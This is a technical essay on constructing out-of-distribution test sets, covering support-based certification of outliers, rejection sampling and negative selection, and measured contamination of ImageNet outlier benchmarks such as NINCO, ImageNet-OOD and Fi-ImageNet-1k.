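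A known limit on the support's diameter lets a finite sample certify that some points lie outside the support. Suppose the support lies on a line and has diameter below 1, and the training points run from 0.2 to 0.9. The support cannot reach 1.2 because it contains 0.2, and it cannot reach −0.1 because it contains 0.9. Everything outside the interval from −0.1 to 1.2 is therefore certified to lie outside the support. Each point within that interval could belong to the support, although no single support could include all of them.

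The same rule works in any number of dimensions. If the diameter is below R, a point is in the certified outside exactly when at least one training point is at a distance of R or more from it. Assuming convexity as well can help a detector decide what to accept, but it doesn't enlarge the certified outside, because the convex hull of a set has the same diameter as the set itself.

Assuming that the inlier and outlier supports are more than τ apart helps only if the builder already has a genuine outlier. The ball of radius τ around that outlier then contains no inliers, just as the ball around a training point contains no outliers. Without a genuine outlier, the gap could be anywhere the sample has not ruled out, and in an unbounded space the builder still cannot certify any point as outside.

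Even unlimited data would leave a margin in the diameter example. If the true support runs from 0.15 to 0.95, the sample will eventually fill that range, but the certified outside will still include only values below −0.05 and above 1.15. For images, the margin can cover nearly the whole space. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an all-black and an all-white image are about 55 apart, the largest distance possible. If a training set contained one nearly black and one nearly white photograph, R would have to be close to 55, and almost no image would be far enough from even one training example to qualify.

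The diameter limit has to come from knowledge of how the data arise. Training points between 0.2 and 0.9 are consistent with a limit of either 1 or 2, and with a limit of 2, only values below −1.1 or above 2.2 are certified to be outside.

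## Rejection sampling with a known training range and with training examples alone

When the training data are synthetic, the experimenter can read the program that generates them and work out its support, the set of examples it could produce. The experimenter can then build outliers by a form of *rejection sampling*, drawing candidates from a wider distribution and discarding every one that falls within that support.

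Someone who has only the training examples can follow the same two steps, but can compare candidates only with those examples. The accepted candidates will all differ from the examples, but some may still be inliers.

### A box with known sides

Suppose each training example is a list of n numbers, drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. The support of the training distribution is then a box in n dimensions. The tester draws candidates the same way from the wider range −c to c. Each number falls between −1 and 1 with probability 1/c, so the whole list lands in the training box with probability c^(−n). This probability is 25% for n = 2 and c = 2, and 39% for n = 10 and c = 1.1.

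Discarding every candidate in the box, boundary included, makes the overlap exactly zero. If the candidates have density q and land outside the box with probability s, the accepted candidates have density q(x)/s outside the box and zero inside it. Producing one accepted candidate takes 1/s draws on average, about 1.3 for the lists of two and 1.6 for the lists of ten.

Disjoint supports make perfect detection possible, but it can still be difficult because the surviving samples can lie very close to the box. With ten numbers and c = 1.1, 63% of the surviving samples have only one number out of range, and that number exceeds the limit by at most 0.1.

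If a list contains enough independent numbers, sampling from the wider range leaves almost no overlap, even without discarding any samples. For 3,072 numbers and c = 1.01, the overlap is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The overlap shrinks much more slowly when the numbers depend on one another.

### Lists that share an interval

Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Positional Attention*. They trained Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on tasks such as sorting a list or computing its running total, then tested the networks on lists with larger values.

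To vary the training lists, they drew two endpoints uniformly between −2 and 2 for each list, then drew every number in the list uniformly between those endpoints. This can produce any list whose values all lie between −2 and 2, so the support is again a box. For the test lists, they drew the endpoints between −2c and 2c, and redrew them whenever both fell between −2 and 2.

The redrawing step checks the endpoints but not the list of numbers drawn between them. If c is 2 and the endpoints are −1 and 3, the pair passes because 3 is out of range. But each number has a 75% chance of falling below 2, so a list of two numbers lies entirely within the training range 56% of the time.

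Back de Luca and colleagues acknowledge that some test lists fall inside the training range. They bound the probability of this at 0.4375 for lists of two at scale 2 and at 0.0034 for lists of eight at scale 10. The table compares the overlap under several sampling schemes. Its figures come from computing the integrals directly, so its 0.38 is a little below the published bound of 0.4375.

| List length and scale | Independent numbers, no discarding | Shared interval, no discarding | Shared interval, endpoints checked | Shared interval, list checked |
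|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 numbers, c = 2 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 8 numbers, c = 2 | 0.0039 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 8 numbers, c = 10 | 0.00000001 | 0.013 | 0.0034 | 0 |

The shared interval causes most of the overlap. If an upper endpoint lies just above 2, every number in the list is likely to stay in range, however long the list is. The overlap therefore falls roughly as 1/(nc²) rather than c^(−n).

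Checking the finished list instead of its endpoints would make the overlap exactly zero. Even in the worst row of the table, it would require generating only about 2.1 lists for every list kept.

The omission doesn't invalidate the paper's main comparison. At scale 10, the standard Transformer's squared error on running totals was about 800 times that of the paper's modified version, and an overlap of 0.34% cannot produce that gap. But at scale 2, about one in nine lists of eight numbers is an inlier, which makes both networks look better outside their training range than they are.

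Two other tasks in the paper have zero overlap without discarding any samples. In one, the training sequences use the letters a to e and the test sequences use f to j. In the other, each input pairs numbers with category labels, which run from 1 to 20 in training and from 21 to 40 in testing. The numbers may overlap, but the disjoint label ranges alone are enough to separate the supports.

### Negative selection

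Without access to the generator, a builder can discard only the candidates that resemble a training example. *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer* (Forrest, Perelson and colleagues, 1994) used this method, now called *negative selection*, to detect when a virus had altered a file. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls it the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to computers. The method imitates the thymus, an organ that destroys immature T cells if they bind to the body's own proteins. The surviving cells can attack whatever they bind to, because it is probably foreign.

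The computer version cuts the protected file into strings of equal length and generates random strings of that length. It discards any random string that matches a protected one and stores the rest. Later it compares the file with the stored strings, and a match means the file has changed.

Two strings match if they agree in at least r consecutive positions. In the paper's small example, r is 2 and the protected strings are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000. The candidate 1100 agrees with 0000 in its last two positions, so the program discards it. The candidate 1101 doesn't agree with any protected string in two adjacent positions, so the program keeps it. It is the only one of the 16 possible strings that survives.

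Exact matching would discard almost nothing, since a random string of any useful length is very unlikely to equal a protected one. The looser rule also lets the program recognise many altered strings with one stored string, but the program must then discard every random string close to a protected one.

The expected number of candidates that rejection sampling must draw grows exponentially with the number of protected strings. Two random 32-bit strings match, meaning they agree in at least r = 8 consecutive positions, with probability 0.0502. If the N protected strings are random and independent, a candidate matches none of them with probability (1 − 0.0502)^N.

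| Protected strings | Share of candidates that survive | Expected survivors among all 4.3 billion 32-bit strings |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.6% | 330 million |
| 250 | 1 in 390,000 | 11,000 |
| 500 | 1 in 150 billion | 0.03 |

With 500 protected strings, there is probably no survivor. Faster search algorithms exist, including some that take time proportional to the number of protected strings, but they don't help if there is none.

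Forrest and colleagues tested the formula on random strings. They needed an average of 69 candidates to get 46 survivors when protecting 8 strings, and 34,915 when protecting 128. The second figure is close to the 33,561 that the formula predicted.

Rejection sampling needed far fewer candidates on real files. A DOS program called more.com gave 655 protected strings, and with r = 9 the formula predicts that about 1 candidate in 11 million survives. Finding ten survivors should therefore have taken over 100 million candidates, but it took about 7,300. The ten then detected a virus in all 100 trials, though the test was easy because the virus changed dozens of strings. The formula failed because program code is repetitive. Many protected strings rule out the same candidates, which leaves more of the space open.

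A larger r also reduces computation because fewer candidates are rejected. Forrest and colleagues recommend a match probability of about 1/N, at which roughly 37% of candidates survive. For 500 random 32-bit strings, that probability corresponds to an r of 12 or 13. But a larger r shrinks the neighbourhood around each protected string, so the survivors can lie closer to the inliers.

### Holes

Some altered strings match no possible survivor. D'haeseleer (1996) analyses these strings, known as *holes*, in *An Immunological Approach to Change Detection*. In the small example, the string 1000 is not in the file, but it begins like 1011 and ends like 0000. Any candidate that matches 1000 in two adjacent positions also matches one of those two protected strings, so the program has already discarded it. Four of the 12 strings not in the file are holes: 0010, 0110, 1000 and 1010.

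The same thing happens whenever two protected strings share r − 1 consecutive bits in the same positions. Joining the start of one to the end of the other gives a string in which every run of r bits comes from one of the two originals. If this string is not in the file, it is a hole. D'haeseleer also proves that holes can arise under any matching rule in which every string matches equally many others.

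For 250 random strings of 32 bits and r = 8, he counted about 518 million holes, or 12% of all possible strings. Adding survivors cannot bring the miss rate for random changes below 12%. With r = 9, there were only about 2 million holes, or 0.05%. Holes may explain a discrepancy in the 1994 experiments, where 46 survivors should have missed 9.4% of random changes regardless of how many strings they protected. They missed 8.5% with 8 protected strings but 15.7% with 128.

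Holes tend to lie close to the protected strings. D'haeseleer points out that this can be useful when the protected strings describe normal behaviour, since small departures from it may be acceptable. It is harmful when the target is a virus, because viral code uses the same kinds of instructions as the program it infects.

Discarding candidates that closely resemble training examples has a similar effect when the aim is to build outliers. It removes any outliers in the neighbourhoods of the training examples, so the resulting test leaves out some of the hardest cases. Unseen inliers are also most likely to be in those neighbourhoods, so shrinking them produces harder outliers but also more inliers mislabelled as outliers.

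### A guarantee about the sample

Negative selection guarantees that no survivor matches a protected string. This is enough for a file that should never change, because the protected strings are all the inliers, so the support is known, as it is for the box.

D'haeseleer reports that by 1996 research was moving towards patterns of activity, such as the sequences of requests that a running program makes to the operating system. A record of normal activity is only a sample, so the program may later make a normal sequence of requests that the record lacks. A candidate that survived rejection may match that sequence or even be identical to it.

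Suppose training pairs are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, candidates are drawn between −2 and 2, and the builder doesn't know the training range. If the builder has 50 training pairs and discards every candidate within 0.1 of one of them, about 19% of the remaining candidates are still inliers, compared with 25% before any discarding. With 1,000 training pairs, the contamination falls to about 0.04%, but the builder also discards many genuine outliers just outside the training range. A builder who knew the range would have no contamination and would keep those outliers.

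A larger radius would remove more of the inliers, but choosing one large enough requires the same kind of assumption as support estimation. The 3/n bound doesn't apply either, because the builder saw the sample before choosing the region of surviving points. The same distinction between known rules and examples alone arises when builders reject points in a generator's latent space, the set of short vectors that the generator turns into images.

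### Uniform artificial outliers

The simplest way to construct outliers is to draw each feature uniformly over some range, often that of the data, and keep every sample. Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) found that benchmarks had used only two methods, both simple, to generate fully synthetic data specifically for outlier detection. One draws inliers from a single Gaussian and outliers from a uniform distribution.

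A Gaussian density is positive everywhere, so all of those outliers are inliers under the support definition. How much this matters in practice depends on the number of features. Suppose the inliers come from a standard two-dimensional Gaussian and the outliers are uniform between −4 and 4 in each direction. The smallest circle that holds 95% of the inliers covers 29% of the square, so even the best possible detector has an FPR95 of 29%. With ten features, the best possible FPR95 falls to about 0.5%.

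In high dimensions, contamination is therefore rarely the main problem with uniform outliers. A uniformly random 32-by-32 image looks like static and is easy to tell from a photograph, so good results on such images are weak evidence about harder cases.

Contamination matters less when artificial outliers serve only for training. Suppose a classifier learns to separate equal numbers of real examples, with density p, and artificial ones, with density u. The ideal classifier gives an input x a probability of

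p(x) / (p(x) + u(x))

of being real. If u is constant, this rises with p, so a cutoff on the classifier's output is the same as a density threshold. The artificial points that land among the inliers do no harm here, since the classifier needs them to compare dense regions with sparse ones. But the result depends on the choice of coordinates, as with any density threshold.

A survey by the same two researchers, *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones* (2020), treats the different construction methods as versions of one general problem. It compares the two most common uses of artificial outliers on benchmark data, examines the effect of the number of features, and describes a process for choosing among the methods.

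### What a score outside the support measures

A tester may build a region with exactly zero overlap and measure a learner's accuracy there. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove two theorems about what the learner could have known in *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*. The possible inputs form an infinite list, and an unknown rule labels each input 0 or 1. The learner knows a set of candidate rules that includes the true one. It receives labelled examples drawn from a training distribution Q, and the tester measures its error under another distribution P.

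If Q gives every input positive probability and the set of candidate rules is finite, the same sample size is enough for every rule in the set. Any two rules disagree on some input, which will eventually appear in training and rule one of them out. If there are M rules and each pair disagrees on inputs with at least a share α of the training probability, the chance that n examples fail to distinguish some pair is at most M(M − 1)(1 − α)^n. For ten rules and α = 1%, 746 examples bring this below 5%.

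If Q leaves some inputs out, this can fail with as few as three candidate rules. With only two possible labels, at least two of any three rules agree on each input, so some pair agrees on infinitely many inputs. Suppose Q draws only from the inputs where that pair agrees. The training examples are then identical under both rules, so the learner must make the same predictions whichever is true. Wherever the rules disagree, those predictions are wrong under one of them. If the rules disagree on a share Δ of the test inputs, the learner's error rates under the two rules add up to at least Δ, so one of them is at least Δ/2.

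For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers and training includes only even ones. One rule labels a number 1 if it is divisible by 4. The other rule gives even numbers the same labels but labels every odd number 1. A learner can't tell which rule is true, however many even numbers are in the training data. If half the test numbers are odd, every learner has an error of at least 25% under one of the two rules.

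A score in a zero-inlier space therefore measures how well the learner's built-in tendencies fit the rule the tester chose for that region. These tendencies come from the learner's design and training procedure. A learner can score low even if it used its examples well, because the examples may have been equally consistent with a different rule outside the support.

The experiments on positional attention compared a standard Transformer with a modified version, both trained on running totals. In the standard version, the weight that each position gives to the others depends on the values in the list, while in the modified version it depends only on the positions. Both had squared errors of about 0.000005 or 0.000006 inside the training range, but at scale 10 the standard version's error was 1.09 and the modified version's was 0.0013. The training data were the same, so the difference comes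 from the design. The modified design suits running totals because the positions to be added don't depend on the values.

A good score in one such region doesn't guarantee a good score in another. Yang, Li and colleagues prove that for any set of more than two rules and any number of training inputs, someone can choose the inputs so that no learner recovers every rule in the set. In the positional attention experiments, the modified network lost its advantage on the task with new letters, which requires looking up which letter followed an earlier one, and both versions did poorly. Back de Luca and colleagues suspect that the modified design makes such look-ups hard to learn.

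A network of this kind stores a learned vector for each letter, and training gave it no examples from which to learn the vectors for f to j. This may be a simpler reason why both versions failed. In the task with new category labels, however, the digits in a label such as 23 had all appeared in training, and the modified network again did better than the standard one.

A detector trained only on inliers has even less information, because all its examples carry the same label. Yang, Li and colleagues identify when such examples are still enough to tell inliers from outliers. If the candidates are infinite sets of inliers, and any two of them share at most d inputs, then d + 1 distinct training examples identify the true set, and therefore the outliers too. For instance, if the inliers are the points of some straight line on a grid, two examples determine the line, and every grid point off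 it must be an outlier. They also prove that without a limit on the overlap, no fixed number of examples is enough for every candidate. Photographs have no such limit, since two plausible supports for CIFAR-10 could easily share more than 50,000 images, and a training set of those images would fit both.

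## Image test sets checked by hand: NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k

Photographs aren't generated by a program whose code would show the limits of the training distribution, so people who build image tests usually rely on labels. They take a public dataset whose class names differ from those of the training set and count every picture in it as an outlier. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a shared benchmark for detectors, follows this practice. Its outliers for CIFAR-10 include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and photographs of places. The benchmark leaves out 2,508 images from two of the outlier sets because they overlap with the CIFAR classes despite the different class names.

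The problem is worse for ImageNet-1k, a standard dataset for training and testing image classifiers. It has 1,000 classes, about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs. The classes include plates, poles and seashores as well as dog breeds and snakes, so a photograph of almost anything may show one of them.

### How inliers get into an outlier set

*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) defines an outlier for ImageNet-1k as an image that shows no object from any of the 1,000 classes, even in the background. This is a strict version of the definition by label. The paper reports two ways in which supposed outliers do not meet it.

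Sometimes the class itself overlaps with an ImageNet class under another name. For example, a dataset of places has a class *hayfield*, and ImageNet has *hay*. The classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific, but comparing positions in WordNet doesn't catch every overlap. *Police dog* is neither above nor below any other dog class in WordNet, yet most of its photographs show a German shepherd, an ImageNet class.

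In other cases, the class doesn't overlap with any training class, but a photograph in it shows an object from one. A picture of the sky has a plane in it, a picture of a table knife includes a plate, or an example of a striped texture is a zebra. Comparing class names can't find these images, so someone has to look at the pictures.

Bitterwolf and colleagues checked by hand eleven outlier sets that researchers had used with ImageNet-1k. They drew 400 random images from each set, looked for ImageNet objects, and excluded unclear images. In three of the sets, more than half of the remaining images contained an ImageNet object. At this sample size, each percentage has a margin of error of up to about five points, which is small compared with the differences between the sets.

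### What contamination does to a score

Suppose a share c of the supposed outliers are inliers. If a detector accepts a share a of these hidden inliers and a share f of the genuine outliers, its measured FPR95 is

c · a + (1 − c) · f

A perfect detector accepts no genuine outliers, so f is 0. If the hidden inliers resemble the inliers used to set the threshold, the detector accepts 95% of them, and its FPR95 is 0.95c. Its AUROC equals the upper limit from the first section, 1 − c/2. When half the images labeled as outliers are inliers (c = 0.5), its FPR95 is 47.5% and its AUROC is 0.75.

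In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) ran 21 detectors on top of EVA-02, a strong image classifier. They tested them on the eleven full outlier sets and on the samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues had cleaned, which have between 151 and 383 images each. For comparison, the table gives the lowest FPR95 that any detector reached.

| Outlier set | Contamination c | Perfect detector, 0.95c | Best measured, full set | Best measured, cleaned sample |
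|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 50.7% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 36.3% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 30.5% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 25.6% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
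| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 2.4% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

On nine of the eleven full sets, the real detectors score better than the perfect one because they reject images that do contain an ImageNet object. On Places, they seem to have accepted only about 36% of the hidden inliers, whereas the formula assumes 95%. The estimate is rough because the best detector differed between the full set and the cleaned sample, but the gap is too large to be sampling error. Presumably a pole at the edge of a landscape looks little like the photographs the classifier was trained on for the class *pole*.

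A contaminated test set can therefore reward a detector for a mistake. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an empty desert road with a pole beside it. A Vision Transformer, the stronger of two classifiers, recognised the pole with high confidence, and the test counted this as a false acceptance. ResNet-50, an older network, missed the pole, and the test credited it with detecting an outlier. On Species, more than 85% of one strong detector's supposed errors were images that contained an ImageNet object.

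Contamination also hides differences between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared the highest class probability, the usual baseline score, with the Mahalanobis distance on the same Vision Transformer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class, allowing for their spread. Cleaning the Species sample lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the baseline and by 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had made the advantage of the Mahalanobis distance look 7.6 points smaller than it was.

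### Building NINCO

Bitterwolf and colleagues found the existing sets unreliable, so they built their own, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. More than half of the classes come from the Species dataset, and the rest come from collections of food, household objects and places, and from websites such as Flickr.

They first used WordNet's definitions, biological taxonomy and Wikipedia to decide whether a class could be an outlier. An ImageNet class often has several keywords, and they rejected any candidate that fit even one of them. The Sumatran orangutan, for instance, is a different species from *Pongo pygmaeus*, one of the keywords of ImageNet's orangutan class, but they rejected it because another keyword is "orangutan". They accepted the northern elephant seal because, unlike a sea lion, it has no external ears.

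The three researchers then looked at every image in the chosen classes. Because 1,000 classes are too many to remember, the screen also showed the five ImageNet classes that a Vision Transformer ranked most likely. They removed an image if any ImageNet object was even partly visible, or if they couldn't tell. They also removed images that didn't show the intended object, such as photographs of animal tracks. They did the checking themselves instead of hiring online workers so that they could look up difficult cases and decide them consistently.

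The best combination they tested, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, had an average FPR95 of 27.5% over the 64 classes, against 51.9% for the baseline score on the same network. The rate varied widely between classes. This detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which classifiers often took for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which they took for bagels. It is possible to tell the fur seals from sea lions in these photographs, since a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with a fur seal class, named 92% of them correctly.

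NINCO comes with 17 kinds of synthetic image, such as plain black and plain white ones. These contain no objects, so they are free of contamination and need no inspection. They can still expose bad detectors, and some that did well on photographs failed on them. A detector using the Mahalanobis distance on a ConvNeXt classifier accepted every plain black image as an inlier.

### Detecting the source instead of the object

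Cleaning removes the hidden inliers, but scores can still be misleading. Photographs from other collections may differ from ImageNet's in framing, style or processing, and a detector can separate them by those differences alone, even if it cannot recognize that the object is new. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) point out in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* that testing an ImageNet model on Places changes both the classes and the look of the images. They also attribute much of the success of outlier exposure on standard benchmarks to a resemblance between the training outliers and the test outliers.

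Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) raise this objection against NINCO in *ImageNet-OOD*. To avoid it, they took outliers from ImageNet-21k, which was collected by the same procedure as ImageNet-1k. Their set, also called ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

They illustrate the danger with a photograph of an ostrich, which is an ImageNet class. When they zoomed in on the same bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence. But a detector called ViM, which had ranked the original as more of an inlier than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD, ranked the zoomed-in version above only 61.6% of them.

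Much of the reported progress in detection disappeared on the new set, ImageNet-OOD. On OpenImage-O, which comes from another source, the method ASH-B had an average AUROC of 0.901, against 0.846 for the baseline. On ImageNet-OOD, ASH-B scored 0.795 and the baseline 0.798, and none of the other methods beat the baseline by as much as 0.01.

Leftover inliers could also have shrunk these differences, and the checks on ImageNet-OOD were lighter than those on NINCO. After removing all living things and the classes that WordNet places above or below an ImageNet-1k class, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky had 5,074 candidate classes. Checking each against all 1,000 ImageNet classes would have meant about five million comparisons, so they compared only classes that share a direct parent in WordNet, which left 13,831 pairs. They assumed that more distant classes rarely look alike. They spent 20 hours choosing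 classes and another six reviewing images, concentrating on the 1,000 images most similar to ImageNet's validation photographs.

A separate experiment also supports their explanation, so the evidence doesn't come only from a clean outlier set. They compared new classes with paintings, toys and other renditions of familiar ImageNet classes, with the two groups matched for similarity to ImageNet photographs. ViM and two other recent methods flagged the renditions more readily than the new classes. So these methods respond strongly to how an image looks, however much of their lost advantage is due to contamination.

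### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues took their outliers from ImageNet-1k itself, which mistakenly includes some photographs that show nothing from its 1,000 classes. They found these using ReImageNet, a new set of labels for all 50,000 validation photographs.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe that effort in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, with suggestions from image models on the screen. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, and a third of the photographs showed more than one class. Annotators who found no ImageNet object could press "None of ImageNet classes" or "Not sure", and were told to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt.

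Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 photographs that this process had left without a class. Volkov and colleagues count only 1,886 with no ImageNet object, probably because they were still revising the labels. For each of the 2,597, the annotators of the new test had five kinds of evidence:

- a description of the main object by GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model that can read images
- the results of a reverse image search, which sometimes led to the original photograph and its caption
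- the original ImageNet label
- the ImageNet classes that a model trained on images and text ranked closest to the photograph
- the classes to which the ReImageNet annotators had often moved other images with the same original label

One photograph, for example, shows a Denison barb, a freshwater fish that ImageNet had labelled *electric ray*. The annotators had to compare it with every class on the last two lists before accepting it as an outlier.

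In the first stage, two annotators independently labeled each image as an outlier, an inlier or ambiguous. They could label it an outlier only if they could name the object and saw no ImageNet object anywhere in the picture. In the second stage, the labels they agreed on became final. In the third stage, a third annotator joined them to review the disagreements, and an image counted as ambiguous unless all three agreed on a label.

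| ReImageNet's verdict | Images | Confirmed outliers | Showed an ImageNet class | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet-1k class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

The 655 confirmed outliers, with 522 different names, make up Fi-ImageNet-1k. In 358 of them, the object is closely related to its original label, such as a tayra labelled *weasel* or a concert tuba labelled *French horn*. Others are less closely related, such as a cloudy sky labelled *wool*.

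The first row shows that human inspection can miss ImageNet classes. Trained annotators marked 474 images as showing no ImageNet class, although they had a separate button for doubtful cases, and 197 of those images did show one. Without a second check, an outlier set made from these images would have been at least 42% contaminated.

The annotators' error rate was far lower than 42%. About 48,400 of the validation photographs contain an ImageNet object, and the annotators wrongly marked 197 of these, or 0.4%, as having none. Genuine outliers are so rare in ImageNet that this small error rate produced almost as many false outliers as real ones. The same rate would do much less harm in NINCO, which started from classes chosen to be outliers. If 40% of the candidate images for a test contain an ImageNet object and inspectors miss 0.4% of these, about 0.3% of the images in the finished test will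 be contaminated. If they miss 5%, about 3% will be. Nobody has measured the miss rate for NINCO, where the objects to be found are often small and in the background.

### Detector results on Fi-ImageNet-1k

Detectors did far worse on these images than on earlier tests. With EVA-02 as the classifier, the best of the 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0%, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. The lowest FPR95 for any classifier trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet was 64.4%. With 655 images, the margin of error is just under four points, so the gap with the earlier tests is too large to be due to chance.

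Leftover inliers are also an unlikely explanation. If the genuine outliers in the set were as easy to detect as those in NINCO, about 62% of the set would have to be inliers to raise FPR95 from 16.9% to 65.0%. None of the eleven uncleaned sets had that many.

The difficulty of these outliers more likely comes from how they got into ImageNet than from the source they share with the inliers. The people who checked each image had accepted it as one of the 1,000 classes, so the set consists of images that are easy to mistake for inliers. Rozumnyi and colleagues stress the shared source, which leaves fewer differences for a detector to exploit. But ImageNet-OOD comes from nearly the same source, and EVA-02 did almost as well on it as on NINCO. Because of how the images were selected, the 65% on this set is not an estimate of how often a detector would accept a randomly chosen new object.

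Experiments with models that match images to text show that the photographs contain enough information to do better. One way to use such a model is to give it the 1,000 class names along with a list of names for possible outliers, and score an image by

s = A / (A + B)

Here A is the sum of the exponentials of the image's similarities to the class names, and B is the same sum for the outlier names. The closest names therefore dominate each sum. A low score indicates an outlier.

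With outlier names drawn from WordNet, the average FPR95 over eight models was 74.6%. When GPT-5.4 listed 20 lookalikes for each ImageNet class, the average fell to 58.6%, and the best result with any practical list was 51.2%. Rozumnyi and colleagues also supplied the 522 correct names from the test, which cut the average to 13.8% and the best model's rate to 6.0%. A real detector can't have such a list, because nobody knows in advance which new objects it will encounter. The result also supports the annotators' names, but the evidence isn't quite independent, because models of the same kind had helped to choose them.

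### Outliers by label, inliers by support

Rozumnyi and colleagues argue that taking outliers from the same collection keeps differences in style, resolution and camera conditions small, so a detector has to rely on the object itself. They concede that this doesn't remove every such difference.

It also brings the definitions of an outlier into conflict. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class's keywords and asked people to check the results. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) note in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that each checker saw a single proposed label and only had to confirm or reject it, and that the same procedure produced the training and validation sets. If we treat the validation photographs as draws from the training distribution, they lie in its closed support with probability 1, whatever they show. By the support definition, all 655 images are then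 inliers, and the test's contamination is 100%.

The training set probably also contains many images that show no ImageNet class. At the validation set's rate of 655 in 50,000, about 16,000 of the training set's 1.2 million photographs would be of this kind. This is an extrapolation, because ReImageNet covers only the validation set and the two sets are known to differ somewhat. Some images may also occur in both sets. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found duplicates in the training and validation sets. If one of the 655 had a copy in the training set, it would be both an outlier and a training example.

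The best AUROC for EVA-02 on this set is 0.842, which shows that the 655 images are distributed differently from ordinary inliers. But the images could still all lie within the support of the inlier distribution, concentrated in its unusual parts, so detector scores can't determine which definition is right.

One way to reconcile the definitions is to define the training distribution as the one ImageNet's makers intended, which produces only photographs that really show one of the classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues in effect test against that distribution, since they leave the 655 outliers and the 980 ambiguous images out of their inliers. Photographs with no ImageNet object then form a zero-inlier space by definition. However, the classifier learned from the actual training set, including its mistakes. If that set has tropical fish labelled *electric ray*, the classifier was trained to accept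 them, and the test penalises the detector for accepting them too.

*OpenOOD v1.5* avoids the conflict in another way, by defining outliers over pairs of an image and its label. A car is an outlier for a collection of animal photographs because a picture of a car with the label "car" has probability zero there. The Denison barb with its correct name is likewise an outlier for ImageNet, even though ImageNet contains the same photograph under the wrong name. But a detector receives only the image. Two distributions can have no pairs in common and still produce the same photographs, and then no detector can separate them.

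The objection also applies to NINCO, though less directly. A web search for sea lions could easily return a Galápagos fur seal, and the 358 close relatives in Fi-ImageNet-1k show that ImageNet's checkers accepted such images. Using a different source makes it less likely that a particular photograph could have entered ImageNet, but the probability is still not zero.

The 655 images are fair outliers if the aim is to stop a classifier from labeling objects that belong to none of its classes, but they are unsuitable if the test needs outliers that the training process could not have produced.

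### What inspection can guarantee

Inspection can show that particular people, following a stated definition, found no object from the training classes in an image. Because each image is judged separately, anyone who disagrees with a verdict can remove that image and recompute the score. Inspection also finds overlaps that comparing labels would miss, such as the zebra among the striped textures.

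Checking by hand can't establish that the contamination is zero, but an independent check can put a limit on it. If someone re-examines 300 random images from a test set and finds no inliers, the 3/n bound gives a contamination below 1% with 95% confidence. This assumes that the second inspector would notice whatever the first one missed, which fails if both mistake an unfamiliar snake for a different species. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators were not wildlife experts and that suggestions from models may have influenced them.

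Whether a photograph counts as an outlier also depends on how the class names are defined. According to Volkov and colleagues, ImageNet's class *tiger cat* in practice contains striped house cats, oncillas and tigers. They rewrote such definitions to fit the photographs, while Bitterwolf and colleagues relied mainly on WordNet and dictionaries. The same photograph can therefore be an outlier under one set of definitions and an inlier under the other, even if both teams agree on what it shows.

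Annotators cannot classify some images with certainty, however carefully they check. Volkov and colleagues show two photographs of people with white cream on their skin. One appears to be at a festival, which suggests body paint, and the other is on a beach, which suggests sunscreen, an ImageNet class, but the cream could be either substance in both photographs. NINCO and Fi-ImageNet-1k leave such images out, which lowers contamination but makes the test less like ordinary use, where a detector has to score every input. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, the annotators set aside 38% of the candidates for this reason, more than they accepted.

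Finally, checking by hand rules out ImageNet objects only in the images checked, not in the distribution they came from. Another photograph of a fur seal from the same website may have an ImageNet object in the background, so anyone enlarging the test set must check every new image.

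## Building a test absent from web-scale training data

Annotators can check a photograph against ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes, but a dataset scraped from the web has no such list. LAION-400M, for example, consists of 400 million captioned images that a program collected from web pages and nobody sorted by hand. A collection like this covers many test sets that were out of distribution for ImageNet.

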